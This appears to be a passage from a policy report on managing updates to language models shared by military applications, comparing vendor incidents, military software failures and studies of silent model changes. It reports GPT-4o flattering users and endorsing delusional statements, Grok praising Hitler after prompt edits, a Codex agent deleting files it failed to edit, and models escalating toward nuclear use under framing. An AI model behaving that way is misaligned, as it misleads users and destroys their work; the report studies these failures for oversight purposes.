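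xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, promising extra checks on edits, and setting up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted praise for Hitler. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI had updated code that supplies the bot's instructions, and the update restored lines the company had abandoned. Staff noticed the posts the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Engineers experimented with the instructions and found three responsible passages. One told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct. The other two, which sound harmless, told it to match the tone of the post and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. Matching the tone of hateful posts made Grok's replies hateful.

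The public prompts offered limited protection. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a published instruction over the July 4 weekend that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That line may have contributed to the offensive posts, but xAI blamed the lines from the old code. If xAI is right, someone who read only the intended prompt would have missed the instructions that caused the posts. A configuration manager should therefore record the full assembled text that reaches the model, not just the approved file.

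xAI also described the July fault as independent of the underlying language model, in a passage quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). A pinned version would not have prevented it.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the serving software made several Claude models worse in August 2025. Pinning would not have protected customers from these faults either.

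The first began on August 5, when the routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers. The share then rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Some users were affected more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

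The second fault, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from the list of candidates. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug.

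Anthropic's standard tests didn't reveal the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of the final answer may miss it. Privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users were also reporting three sets of symptoms at once. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's server change. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

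Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, which it runs continuously on the live service. A commenter, Mike Hearn, objected that this relied too heavily on evaluations, and noted that the test Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed results without checking them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The criticism is fair, because an ordinary software test can check whether the most probable word is still on the list. That question has a right answer, while the quality of a summary is a matter of judgment.

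### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Claude Code got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems users saw varied widely depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

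On March 4, Anthropic lowered the model's default amount of reasoning before answering because long waits had made the program look frozen. In its tests, quality was slightly lower and waits were much shorter for most tasks. Anthropic explained the change to users in the program, and anyone could restore the old setting. Most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

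On March 26, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to the company, made the bug harder to reproduce. Military operational testing is meant to catch this kind of fault.

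The third change is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical cautious prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal tests. But in combination with other prompt changes, the line made Opus 4.7, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 worse at programming. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

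Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it tells its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. It also promised to roll out changes more slowly when they might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

All times in this table run from the start of the change.

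| Case | Layer changed | Reason | Tests it passed | Share reached | Who noticed | Time to detection; to rollback or fix | Changes afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Better personality, memory and use of feedback | Offline, safety and A/B tests | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | Users and OpenAI staff | About 3 days; about 5 days | Behavior can block a launch; sycophancy tests |
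| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Unknown | None known; the edit bypassed review | Reply bot on X; share unpublished | Users; xAI doesn't say who was first | Unpublished; xAI explained the next day | Public prompts, extra checks, constant monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code supplying the prompt | Unpublished | Unpublished | Reply bot on X; share unpublished | Users and xAI staff | Under 13 hours; 16 hours | Old code removed, system rebuilt |
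| Claude, August 2025: routing | Routing | Unpublished; a server change then worsened it | Standard benchmarks | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% | Users | About 4 weeks; 30 days | Tests on the live service |
| Claude, August 2025: two chip faults | Serving software | Faster processing; better word selection | Standard benchmarks | Unpublished | Users | About a week; 8 to 18 days | Checks for stray characters; more exact calculation |
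| Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | Default reasoning setting | Shorter waits | Internal tests, with a slight loss of quality | Most users kept the new default | Users | Soon after release; 34 days | Slower rollouts |
| Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | Software handling the session's history | Cheaper, faster resumption | Code reviews, software tests, staff use | Sessions idle for over an hour | Users | Over a week to find the cause; 15 days | Staff use the public version; better code review |
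| Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | System prompt | Shorter answers | Weeks of internal tests | Three models; share unpublished | Users, then broader tests | Within 4 days; 4 days | Tests for every prompt change |

How quickly people found a fault depended largely on how strange the output looked. People took hours to notice praise for Hitler, days to notice flattery, and sometimes weeks to notice slightly worse answers. Faults that produce error messages are even easier to find, because software can count the messages. In January 2026, mismatched settings overloaded some of the servers running Claude Opus 4.5, and the disruption lasted about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). A target list with one vehicle missing would look normal, so that fault would be among the slowest to find.

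### What a rollback does not undo

A faulty version of GPT-4o endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI could replace the model in a day, but that couldn't undo anything users had already done with its encouragement, such as quitting a job or no longer speaking to a relative.

Output that stays in circulation can also influence the restored system. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) describes how xAI had to remove Grok's posts separately from repairing the bot. The removal mattered because the bot read earlier posts in a thread before replying, and the faulty instructions had made it reinforce any hate speech it found there. The old summaries in the cautious-prompt example pose the same problem.

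Claude Code produced software that could outlast the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that security professionals warned the tool's declining quality could be dangerous. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation, but this didn't fix code that customers had already put into their own products. Because Anthropic published dates and model names, a company with good records could identify the code from those weeks and review it. Customers have less information about the 2025 routing fault, because they know that 16% of requests went wrong in one hour but not which of their own answers to distrust.

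An AI agent that acts directly on files and programs can do damage that a later version can't repair. While investigating complaints about its programming agent, Codex, OpenAI found reports that when an edit failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again. The file could be lost if the agent was interrupted between the two steps, as OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* explains. Restoring an earlier model would not bring the file back, so the user would need a backup.

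A rollback also restores the problems that the update was supposed to solve. When Anthropic returned to the higher reasoning setting, the long waits probably returned too. Going back to the old GPT-4o removed the flattery, but presumably also the improvements to memory and recent information from the same update. An operator may therefore prefer to correct one fault and keep the rest of the update, as OpenAI first tried to do by editing the system prompt. That is quicker, but it adds another change that nobody has had much time to test.

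Cleaning up after a faulty update could take far longer than rolling it back. Suppose a model on a classified network produced 500 intelligence summaries a day and its operator took 15 days to fix a fault, as Anthropic did with the session bug. Staff would then have 7,500 summaries to recheck, which would take 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. Tracing the plans and decisions that relied on those summaries would take more time. Labeling every summary with its model version, system prompt and date would help staff find the affected ones faster, but they would still have to read each one.

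### What vendors leave out

Most of these accounts exist because customers complained loudly in public. Vendors had no reason to explain changes that made answers slightly worse without anyone noticing, so the times in the table are probably shorter than they would be if it covered all faults. The cases also make testing look worse than it is, because vendors rarely announce faults they catch before release, although GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception.

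Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incident reports. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and it publicly rolled back one. Five updates are too few to estimate a rate, and vendors publish no comparable count of their changes to prompts, filters and serving software.

The accounts also differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI admitted that it launched despite its testers' doubts, and the admission is credible partly because it is embarrassing. xAI has explained much less. In a July 2025 letter, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had added after May and whether its tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before either update. They also linked the May change to Holocaust denial by Grok, which is more serious than off-topic remarks.

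Outsiders can sometimes check a vendor's account of an incident. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt before and after the rollback, and suggested that differences between the two versions could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt that Sunday to reduce the flattery, so some of those differences may have come from the fix. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of Claude Code's declining performance and concluded that the tool had moved away from researching a problem first. LeadDev, which describes the analysis, also quotes a software consultant who complained that Anthropic took about seven weeks after the first change to publish its explanation.

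Government copies may avoid many of these faults. In 2025, the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and under 0.0004% on Google's cloud, compared with 16% at the overall peak. The two chip faults didn't affect those services. In 2026, none of the three Claude Code changes affected customers who connected their own software directly to Claude. An integrator on a classified network would also have its own prompts and serving software, and could make mistakes with them.

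It would also have fewer people to notice those mistakes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the flattery appeared, about a thousand times the number of Department personnel who use generative AI nearly every day. Claude Code's users compared their experiences on Reddit, X and GitHub, which analysts can't do with secret reports. Anthropic struggled to diagnose problems in its own service because privacy controls hid some conversations, and it has said in a sworn statement that it can't see any conversations on a classified network.

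Military users can learn about a new model's faults by waiting while the public uses it first. During a two-week delay, public use would have exposed GPT-4o's flattery with more than a week to spare, and the military release would still have met the Department's 30-day target. But public use can reveal only the faults that the public and military editions share, mostly those in the weights. Civilians would not have seen the line in the cautious prompt.

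## Incidents in shared military and infrastructure software

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a language-model update that disrupted several military functions at once. Other shared software has failed that way, and officials or vendors have usually explained what went wrong.

### The GPS upgrade of January 2010

On January 11, 2010, the US Air Force installed new software in the ground control system that manages the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. SatNews' *U.S. Air Force — Positions Themselves For Improved Global Positioning* (2010) had announced the change four days earlier, with a promise of "no impact to military and civil users" after extensive testing.

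Some military users then began losing the signal. Their receivers had trouble authenticating a new message format, and the same type of receiver was used in at least 86 US weapons systems, SpaceNews reported. The Air Force estimated that the problem could have affected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 800,000 receivers, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. The Air Force said that no weapon already in use had stopped working, although the fault interrupted work on the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone.

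The Associated Press (2010) reported that the Air Force had tested the upgrade, but on other receivers, because its testers had no samples of the affected type. Trimble, the manufacturer, said its own tests had found no problems. Testing more receivers at random might not have helped much. If 1% of receivers have a fault, a random sample of 50 will include no faulty ones about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Testing one receiver of every model would have been better.

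The Air Force first blamed defective software from a contractor, then called it a compatibility problem. A compatibility problem would resemble the targeting tool's undocumented reliance on a confidence figure of 80%, because in both cases each part can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with the other.

GPS World wrote at the time that engineers could roll back the ground software, revise it, or modify receivers in the field. A rollback would have reached every receiver from one place, but it would have removed the upgrade's security improvements. HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January* reports that the Air Force and Trimble found the cause in less than two weeks and began installing a temporary fix. Trimble received a $900,000 contract, partly to find the affected hardware. CBS News reported that the Air Force did not say how long the temporary fix took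 to reach everyone.

No public evidence suggests that the Air Force released the upgrade in stages, which would have been difficult because the ground system serves every receiver. Afterward, it acquired a more representative set of receivers for testing. *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System (GPS)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a draft test plan that covered military receivers along with the satellites and ground software. The next upgrade, in December, did not change the navigation message, according to Air Force Space Command (2010).

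### The F-22s at the date line

A fault can also reach many systems at once without an update. On February 10, 2007, F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan on the type's first overseas deployment when their navigation and communications failed. The pilots tried rebooting without success, and tanker aircraft escorted them back to Hawaii, according to Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007). FlightGlobal reported the number of fighters as 12.

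Time reported that the jets' 1.7 million lines of code contained no instructions for handling the International Date Line. The Air Force refused to confirm this, citing operational security. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the trouble came from the change in longitude, which jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east at the line. For example, if a program stored west as negative, an aircraft moving from 179.99° west to 179.99° east would go from −179.99 to +179.99. Subtracting one from the other would give a movement of 359.98 degrees, almost all the way around the world, when the aircraft had moved 0.02 degrees, or about two kilometers at the equator.

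Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, rushed a software fix to Hawaii. Ten of the jets reached Japan about a week after the failed flight (Johnson, 2007, *Raptors arrive at Kadena*). Nothing public indicates that the Air Force changed a rule because of the incident.

Flying in a group gave the pilots little protection because every F-22 had the same software. The tankers helped because they were a different aircraft with different electronics. If the Air Force had first sent one F-22 across the International Date Line with a tanker, it would have found the fault while the others were still on the ground. Pinning a version would have made no difference, since the approved version already contained the fault and nobody had yet made the kind of flight that triggered it.

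### CrowdStrike and the unstaged file

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Falcon expected 20 input fields, but the file supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The mismatch made Falcon read beyond the memory it should have used, which crashed Windows. About 8.5 million Windows devices went down, according to Reuters' *SpaceX probes for cause of Starlink's global satellite network outage* (2025). Linux and macOS machines kept working because they don't use the file.

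CrowdStrike (2024) explained that a new version of its sensor went through automated and manual tests and then to the company's own staff before reaching customers. The faulty file was Rapid Response Content, which the company sent out separately so that customers could detect new kinds of attack quickly. That content did not go through the same staged release. A customer could therefore have carefully approved a sensor version and still have received the file that crashed it.

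AI services have a similar fast route for edits to system prompts and filters. The fast route is often justified in both cases, because a fix for a new attack or a dangerous answer shouldn't have to wait for the next full release.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file within hours, but technicians still had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That was close to normal, since the number online usually varies by about 1% from week to week. CrowdStrike then added checks on the number of fields and on memory access, broadened its tests, and began releasing content files in stages too.

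This kind of accident can also happen on isolated networks that vendors can't reach, because the network's own staff can install a bad patch. In November 2026, staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) were patching software connected with PHP, a common programming language, when some systems failed to restart. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the agency's classified internal network was disrupted for three days. The NSA called this "temporary degradation" and said that mission-critical capabilities still worked.

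### Starlink and the front in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on July 24, 2025. ISPreview's *Starlink Says Global Broadband Outage Caused by Internal Software Failure* (2025) reports that the service had more than 6 million customers and that the failure affected all terminals. SpaceX told resellers that it had been installing new software on ground computers when a rare mix of factors overloaded the core network. It hasn't said publicly whether it was installing the software in stages.

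Outside measurements fit that account. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) found that every region failed at once, which pointed to the central software that directs traffic. Faulty satellites would have caused trouble that moved from region to region as they passed overhead, since each takes 91 to 95 minutes to circle the Earth. Service came back unevenly as terminals reconnected.

Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Kohanets reported that Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said combat missions continued without live video during the outage. The troops could at least tell that the video was gone, and they adapted.

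SpaceX promised to find the cause and prevent a repeat, but it doesn't appear to have published any new rule for software releases. Jeans reports in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* that an outage in August left two dozen unmanned US Navy vessels off California without communications for almost an hour. Notebookcheck's *Starlink global outage happens again with satellite Internet service down* describes another on September 15 that reached the Ukrainian front. These two outages may have had other causes, but the affected forces still depended on one network.

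Two changes to Starlink in 2026 show how much advance knowledge can matter. On February 5, SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine. Most Ukrainian users had already registered and had no serious trouble, while Russian units lost a means of communication for several days, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research center. On the night of October 13, a new limit on how fast a terminal could move took effect without warning on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Ukrainian troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Commanders also reported losing drones, according to Kullab (2026) in *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces*.

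Both changes reached large numbers of terminals at once, but only the October change came without notice to the Ukrainians. Its cause is still unclear, and Washington did not officially confirm imposing any restrictions, according to Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026). A source at Ukraine's defense ministry said on October 15 that the service was working again, but ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink satellite access is fully back after weeklong disruption* (2026) reported full restoration only on October 24.

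### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Slow updating was the danger in February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot air defense battery failed to track it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, blamed the failure on a timing fault.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had only 24 bits for the number, so each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, the error was:

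- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 meters per second, so it covers about 575 meters in that time. GAO gives 687 meters, which implies a speed of about 2,000 meters per second. After the computer detected an object, it predicted a small area of sky, called the range gate, where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. With either figure, the range gate was in the wrong place.

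The Army had two weeks' warning:

- **February 11:** Israeli data showed that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous use.
- **February 16:** The Army released corrected software.
- **February 21:** It warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was coming. It didn't say how long was too long.
- **February 25:** The battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.
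- **February 26:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The Patriot loses a target when the range gate shifts by 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the 20% shift after 8 hours in the Israeli figures would reach 50% after 20 hours. Army officials didn't do this calculation before the attack because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long.

Slow updates can be deadly, as they were at Dhahran, where soldiers died because of a fault that programmers had fixed nine days earlier. The delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime. A staged release could have lengthened it. If the Army had first tried the software for a week at one battery elsewhere, the fix would not have reached Dhahran until March.

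The case is weaker support for a general deadline such as the Department's 30-day target, because the software reached Dhahran ten days after its release and was still too late. Urgent repairs need a faster route than routine new versions, and they should go first to the units most exposed to the fault. The Army also had a remedy that didn't require shipping anything. Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so telling units to reboot every eight hours would have been better than the message the Army sent.

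Afterward, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long run times did not cause other problems.

### Visible and unnoticed failure

| Incident | Did an update cause it? | Reach | Staged release? | Recovery | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, 2010 | Yes | Up to 10,000 receivers | Apparently not | Cause found in under 2 weeks; repairs took longer | Receivers lost the signal |
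| F-22, 2007 | No | 12 aircraft | No new release | About a week | Navigation and communications failed |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | About 8.5 million devices | Not for this file | About 10 days | Computers crashed |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Yes, according to SpaceX's message to resellers | All terminals | Unpublished | About 2.5 hours | Terminals lost their connection |
| Patriot, 1991 | No; an update was the remedy | One battery failed; others shared the fault | Unpublished | 15 days from the Israeli data to the new software | Possibly nothing |

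Like these systems, a language model shared by several military applications has many users who depend on the same code or central service. A single speed limit disrupted Ukrainian reconnaissance, logistics and drone strike units, even though they had separate missions and terminals.

The comparison is weaker for detecting faults. A pilot whose screens go dead knows to follow the tanker, but users of a language model that has become worse have no obvious reason to switch to something else, because it will usually still produce fluent summaries of the usual length.

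Of these cases, the Patriot failure is the most similar to the cautious prompt. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a summary of an *Aviation Week* article, states that the system did not display the Scud to the crew. It attributes the failure to the missile's unusual speed, but GAO's explanation is more reliable because GAO checked the program and found the clock error. If the summary is right about the display, though, the crew had the same problem as a commander with an empty target list. In both cases, a number drifted until it crossed a limit, and a real target disappeared without an error message.

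The Israelis had found the drift because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing that they might cause an unexpected shutdown. An operator can save a language model's inputs and outputs with less risk, and compare them with the original reports later. Predicting when the model will fail is harder. The Patriot's error grew by the same amount with every tick, so a single measurement was enough to calculate the 20-hour limit. A language model's errors follow no such formula, so an operator who finds one bad summary can't use it to calculate which target a later summary will omit.

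## Experiments on how behavior shifts between model versions and prompts

No formula predicts how an update will change a language model's answers, so researchers ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the results. They have done this often for arithmetic, medicine and programming, but much less for military advice.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A widely read early comparison came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They left the system prompt at its default and kept the temperature at 0.1, so that random word choice would explain little of the difference. Some of GPT-4's results were:

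| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% right | 51.1% right |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% right | 82.4% right |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Sensitive questions that it should refuse (100) | 21% answered | 5% answered |
| Programming problems (50), code as delivered | 52% passed | 10% passed |
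| The same code without the text around it | 52% passed | 70% passed |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% right | 37.8% right |

The results in the two programming rows depend heavily on how the code was scored. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the programs from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June code was better than the March code. A programmer who copied the code by hand would have noticed an improvement, but most of it would have failed in an automated system that ran it directly.

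*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* made this objection to the paper's first version, which checked only whether the code ran as delivered. The critics also noticed that the original arithmetic test used only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", usually without doing the divisions.

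Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test in a revision. The March version still scored 84%, while a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. The critics' results probably differ because they left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas most composites in the revised test are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have recognized composites with small factors and guessed at the rest.

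The critics concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but its capabilities had not. That is a fair answer to the rumor that GPT-4 was getting worse, but it wouldn't help an operator much, because a targeting tool with a 70% cutoff reacts to the number the model outputs, even if a better prompt would have produced a different one.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

The March and June versions of GPT-4 had separate names, so customers could tell them apart. Other researchers look for changes that happen while the name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap method:

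1. Every hour, send the model the letter "x" and ask for a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply.
2. Record the probabilities that the service reports for the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Average each token's log probability over 24 requests and compare it with the average for the next 24.
4. Report a change if the gap is far larger than the service's normal fluctuations.

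In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one extra training step. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, and Microsoft's four Azure endpoints had two. No provider confirmed a change, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

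The Azure results are consistent with Microsoft's promise of fixed weights, because new hardware can also trigger the alarm. But if the alarms were correct, something other than the customer's prompt affected the outputs.

For the many services that don't report probabilities, which are the majority, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. With randomness turned down, the model alternates between the two, and a slight change to the model makes it settle on one. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog explains one. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Customers could have learned this from the changelog,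 but their software would have kept using the old name.

A third method sends 800 short requests for each check. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested it by changing a model's family, version, serving software, numerical precision and temperature. It detected four of these changes at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect the fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, the method flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, but reported no change to the model itself.

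*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents. In May 2026, eight runs gave an average effect of 1.176 on the study's scale. In June, eight more runs of the same experiment all gave exactly zero. The researchers called a silent model update the "only plausible explanation". That is too confident, because the zeros could also have come from a change in answer format that the experimenters' program could not read.

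Identifying a model is easier than proving that nobody has altered it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. But knowing that a service is running a particular version of GPT-4o doesn't prove that its configuration hasn't changed since last month. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety tests. Six also have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

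Unlike these outsiders, the operator of a classified network with its own copy of the weights can check the file's digital fingerprint against the one recorded at approval. It can also keep a similar record of the system prompt and server settings. GenAI.mil users would find it harder to arrange hourly test prompts, because the portal had no API in September.

### Right answers lost in an update

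A detector can show that a model has changed, but testers need questions with known answers to find out whether it has become worse at a particular job. They can then count negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong:

**negative flip rate = (questions right before and wrong after) ÷ (questions right before)**

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) calculated this rate for five updates of small open models. For each update, the old and new versions answered the same 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

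| Update | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right answers before | Of those, wrong after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% |

Llama 3.1 lost 277 correct answers and gained about 260, so its average score barely changed. On difficult mathematics problems, the new Mistral version was 1.8 points more accurate than the old one, yet it failed 55% of the problems the old one had solved.

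These rates are probably higher than they would be for the models that the Department buys. The tested models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered the MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning first. They answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so some of the right answers lost between versions must have been lucky guesses. On grade-school mathematics, where Qwen 2.5 solved about 90% of the problems, Qwen 3 failed only 2.6% of the problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved.

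GPT-4, a larger model, scored 4.2 percentage points lower on the medical exam in June 2023 than in March, and 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version therefore missed between 4.2% and 8.2% of the exam questions after the March version had answered them correctly. That is roughly 5% to 9% of the March version's correct answers.

An update that improves average performance only slightly can also change many answers. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of negative flips, found more of them in updates that improved performance less. When a vendor calls an update minor, the customer may therefore still have little idea how many answers will change.

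In a hypothetical example, an operator tests a new version on 1,000 past cases from the three applications that share a model.

| Application | Cases | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summaries | 600 | 480 (80%) | 24 | 72 | 528 (88%) | 5.0% |
| Planning | 300 | 225 (75%) | 15 | 30 | 240 (80%) | 6.7% |
| Target suggestions | 100 | 90 (90%) | 18 | 3 | 75 (75%) | 20.0% |
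| All | 1,000 | 795 (79.5%) | 57 | 105 | 843 (84.3%) | 7.2% |

Overall accuracy rises by almost five points, but the targeting tool loses a fifth of its right answers. The overall figure doesn't show this loss because targeting supplies only a tenth of the cases. If each application counted equally, average accuracy would fall slightly, from 81.7% to 81.0%. A configuration board should therefore review each application separately. It should also examine the 18 lost targeting cases one by one, since an analyst may find that they all involve the same kind of vehicle.

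Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips, the correct answers that an update turns wrong, from several signals, including how confident the new version was. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence predicted these flips well when they already knew which questions the old version had answered correctly. On the full set of questions, which is closer to real use, it was only somewhat better than chance. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version changed accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points in three trials. An operator would have to keep both versions running to get this uncertain benefit.

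Using a second model to grade the answers complicates automated testing further, because that model gets updates too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports tests of five updates to models that scored essays. The new version graded more harshly or more leniently in all five, and a standard measure of agreement between raters clearly changed in four. With Claude Sonnet, agreement improved from version 4 to 4.5 and then fell from 4.5 to 4.6. A board that compares this month's scores with last year's should keep the grader's version fixed as well, or have the new grader score the old answers again.

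### Prompt wording and narrow training

The same sentence in a prompt can have different effects on two versions of a model. In the prime-number test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step. In March, this instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it raised accuracy only from 51.0% to 51.1%, because the new version gave an answer without working through the steps. An operator who relies on a line in the prompt to keep a summarizer careful needs to retest that line after each update, even if nobody has edited it.

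Small changes in wording can also alter military advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed a model's decisions. In their own test of framing, they added sentences to nuclear crisis scenarios. One said that the state's survival was at stake, and another raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. That may be partly reasonable, since a threat to a state's survival is relevant information, whereas the line in the cautious prompt added no facts about the vehicles.

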